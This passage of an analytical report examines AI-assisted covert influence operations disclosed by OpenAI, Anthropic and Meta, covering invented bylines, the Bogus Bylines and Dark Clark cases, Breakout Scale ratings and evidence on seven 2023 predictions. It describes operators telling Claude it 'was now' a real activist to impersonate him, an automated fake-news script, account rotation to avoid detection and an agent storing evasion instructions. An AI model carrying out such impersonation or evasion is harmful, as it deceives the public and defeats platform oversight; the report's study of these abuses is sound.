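Rybar also seems to have wanted to sell its services. One user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services for unnamed clients, including managed X and Telegram accounts, paid articles in French-language media and a network of amplifiers. In another prompt, a user asked for edits to a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa, with agents and large events on the ground. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity in Africa that matched these proposals.

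### Authors who did not exist

An operation without popular accounts can reach an audience by placing articles in existing publications. Many of No Bell's articles appeared on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a political analyst with a doctorate from the University of Bergen in Norway. OpenAI found no trace of him in the university's library or Norway's national research database. His photograph matched that of a law student in St Petersburg on a Russian legal networking site.

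OpenAI found Godsin's name on 53 articles, including one in South Africa's Sunday Independent. The articles praised Russia's role in the Central African Republic, for example, or accused a German arms manufacturer of using a South African subsidiary to evade export controls. OpenAI did not establish that ChatGPT had written all 53. The operation had much less success on Facebook, where its most popular page had about 3,000 followers when Meta removed it and three newer pages had almost none.

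Bogus Bylines did the same on a larger scale. Its Iranian operators used seven invented names, most with American biographies and matching social media profiles. They had ChatGPT revise long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and write pitch letters to editors. Antoniuk reported that nearly 100 articles, including republished copies, appeared in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers. OpenAI thought the operators were probably a commercial firm working for a client, but could not identify them.

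One of the seven was Ervin B. Hoskins, a supposed freelance writer. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) reports that a small Florida newspaper published his column warning Americans about the consequences of the war, and that similar pieces appeared in Middle East Monitor and Daily Kos. One of the personas had written in the community section of Daily Kos, where a disclaimer says that staff do not review posts before publication, according to Bot Mutiny. Meta had also encountered another of the names, Michael Harrison, when it stopped an Iranian campaign in March 2026, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026). The operation kept placing articles for months afterwards.

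Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that AI had helped the Iranians write language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. This is plausible for people who write English as a second language. Language models made an old method easier for people who already used it. Russia's Alice Donovan had published in CounterPunch ten years earlier without a language model, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes how Chinese operators had already placed anti-American articles in mainstream Latin American outlets.

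The July 2020 forecast was that people would pass off machine-written text as that of "a person of interest". Godsin and Hoskins do not fit this, because no reader had heard of them, but a case involving people linked to the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK fits better. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how they copied a real activist's Telegram account and had Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style. They told Claude in Persian that it was now this man and used it to hold political conversations with his contacts, apparently without their knowledge.

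This case meets the test for impersonation because the contacts knew the man whose name was on the messages. Among the disclosed operations, however, invented authors are much more common than impersonated real people. They are also safer for the operator, because no real person can come forward to deny having written the messages.

### Why Dark Clark's rating says little about generated text

Dark Clark was the first operation that OpenAI rated a 5. The Russians behind it apparently controlled the Social Research Center, a supposed research organisation that, according to Antoniuk, claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Its nominal leader was an invented woman called Mia Clark. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to report to a superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign material.

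The operators reported that in May 2026 they had sent Peruvian schools an email that appeared to come from Lima's education authority. It told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles detest. The Peruvian and Polish press ran stories about this, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament, which fits step 5. A person could have written such an email in a few minutes. It succeeded because the sender looked official and the subject was bound to anger people in Poland.

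Other cases involved audio. Johnson describes a fake recording of the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. In another, released during protests in Bolivia in May, a supposed water company employee said the government was about to cut off La Paz's water, which the government denied. The operators used ChatGPT to write scripts for recordings and to create fake leaked documents, some of which circulated online. But the rating covers the whole operation, including the work of its local employees, so it doesn't measure how much of the reach came from generated text.

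The operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI did not take their reports at face value. A denial or fact-check is stronger evidence that a story spread, though it may also introduce the story to new people.

### How other investigators' findings compare

Meta reached a conclusion similar to OpenAI's in May 2024. KQED reported that several of the covert operations Meta had recently removed used AI, but that this had not affected its ability to disrupt them. The two companies see different stages of this kind of work, since OpenAI sees prompts and Meta sees posts and accounts. They also help each other, and a lead from Meta started the No Bell investigation.

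Anthropic's report of September 2026 describes more automation than most of OpenAI's reports do. One person in the Gaibandha district of Bangladesh ran a program called "fake_news_3.py", which prompted Claude for batches of 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 descriptions of images. About 100 batches produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories. Other software turned them into audio and video for livestreams aimed at rural supporters of the Awami League, a Bangladeshi party that had lost power in 2024. The person wrote that "no one knows the news is fake" and rotated through 29 accounts to avoid detection. Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or paid for this.

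The MEK operation used a shared AI agent that kept instructions between sessions, including approved sources and ways to avoid detection. People still supervised it closely. A committee approved content and managers reviewed corrections, so it lacked the independence of the swarms that Schroeder and colleagues describe.

Someone in Kenya had Claude write batches of 50 tweets praising a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and used the same method to advertise shops. Anthropic found the case through a tip from OpenAI about someone who had returned to OpenAI's services after a ban. Operators who lose access to one company's model may therefore move to another's.

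Anthropic also uses the Breakout Scale, but its ratings are hard to compare with OpenAI's. It gave the Bangladeshi operation a 3 because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them. OpenAI gave Nine-emdash Line a 2 for activity on several platforms with little engagement. By that standard, the Bangladeshi operation would also be a 2. When rating an operation directed by the United Arab Emirates, Anthropic wrote that a rating above 3 would require evidence of broad public attention or policy impact, whereas OpenAI gave a 4 for articles on regional news sites.

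Google and Microsoft can compare what a user generates with what later appears on their own platforms. Google owns both Gemini and YouTube, and Microsoft sells AI services and owns LinkedIn, where the Burke Institute promoted itself. The No Bell user generated at least one image with Gemini, so Google probably held records of that operation that OpenAI lacked.

Independent investigators start from published text, so they can find operations that no AI company can see, such as CopyCop, which probably ran open models. But they can rarely tell which text came from a model unless the operators are careless, and they almost never learn what the operators wanted.

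### Who chooses the cases

AI companies choose which cases to publish, and none publishes a random sample. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. OpenAI's ratings rose from 2 or below in May 2024 to 5 in October 2026, but this does not show that operations became more effective. The company may have become better at finding large operations or less interested in reporting small ones.

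The companies also have an interest in showing that they police their products well. OpenAI's June 2026 report concerned Chinese accounts that criticised American data centres and, in one case, OpenAI itself. OpenAI depends on these data centres and described them in the report as a foundation of American technological leadership. The evidence of fake accounts may be sound, but OpenAI had an unusual stake in how readers saw the debate over data centres. It did acknowledge that the campaigns had exploited existing public concerns and had not spread beyond their own accounts.

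Two independent lists could give an idea of how many operations remain hidden. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If one investigator finds $n_1$ operations that use a certain model, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ appear on both lists, the total is about

$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose OpenAI finds 30 operations that used ChatGPT, researchers working from published posts find 40, and 12 are on both lists. If the lists are independent, the total is about 100, and about 42 operations are on neither list. In practice this estimate would probably be too low, because both investigators are more likely to catch careless operators and companies exchange tips, so the lists overlap more than independent ones would.

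### The seven predicted changes

Goldstein and colleagues published their seven predictions in January 2023. The evidence since then supports some of them better than others.

| Predicted change | Mark | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| More propagandists, and more kinds of them | Partly seen | One person automated a fake-news operation in Bangladesh, but most exposed operators are states, contractors or organised political groups |
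| Firms for hire become more important | Not seen | Firms appear often, but they already did in May 2024 |
| Campaigns grow larger | Partly seen | The Russian-run site DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day after adopting GPT-3, but this is one site |
| Existing tactics become cheaper | Partly seen | Operators hand over writing, translation and reports, but nobody has published what they save |
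| New tactics appear | Seen | Claude held live conversations in the name of a real activist |
| Messages become more credible and persuasive | Partly seen | Editors accepted articles that ChatGPT had revised, but DC Weekly's rewritten articles were no more persuasive than the old ones |
| Propaganda becomes harder to discover | Partly seen | New wording defeats searches for copied text, but prompts have exposed whole operations |

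The mark for firms for hire depends on a rough count. At least two of the five operations in OpenAI's first report involved contractors, the Israeli company STOIC and the Russian company behind Doppelganger. Four of the nine operations from 2026 in the table of ratings show signs of commercial work: Fish Food, Trolling Stone, Data Center Bandwagon and Bogus Bylines. The share is about the same, though the numbers are far too small to rule out a change. Contracts and price lists from before and after 2022 would be better evidence, because they would show whether firms that automated their writing won more clients.

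To find out whether language models brought in new propagandists, investigators would have to search equally hard for individuals and states. Each year, they could take a random sample of suspicious networks on one platform, trace who ran each one, and record whether the operator was new to propaganda and used a language model.

Platforms could measure how campaigns changed in size by comparing posts per operator before and after a known date when the operation adopted a model. They would also need to track similar operations that did not use a model, in case all campaigns were growing. To measure the change in costs, they would need one operator's payroll from before and after adoption. OpenAI saw wage scales in Dark Clark's reports and a budget in Rybar's proposals, but single figures like these cannot show a saving.

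OpenAI probably has the data to test whether ChatGPT made the articles more credible. The people behind Bogus Bylines gave ChatGPT drafts to revise, so the company should have both versions of many articles. It could show both to editors and ordinary American readers without saying which was which. If editors accepted the revised versions more often, but readers found both equally convincing, the model would have helped the operation get its articles published without making its propaganda more persuasive.

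The most difficult question to judge is whether propaganda has become harder to discover, because the operations that are hardest to discover are missing from every list. Comparing how long exposed operations lasted would also be misleading. Investigators can so far have found only those 2026 operations that lasted less than a year, which makes recent operations look short-lived. A platform could instead run harmless test networks, half written by people and half by a language model, and time how long its investigators took to find each one.
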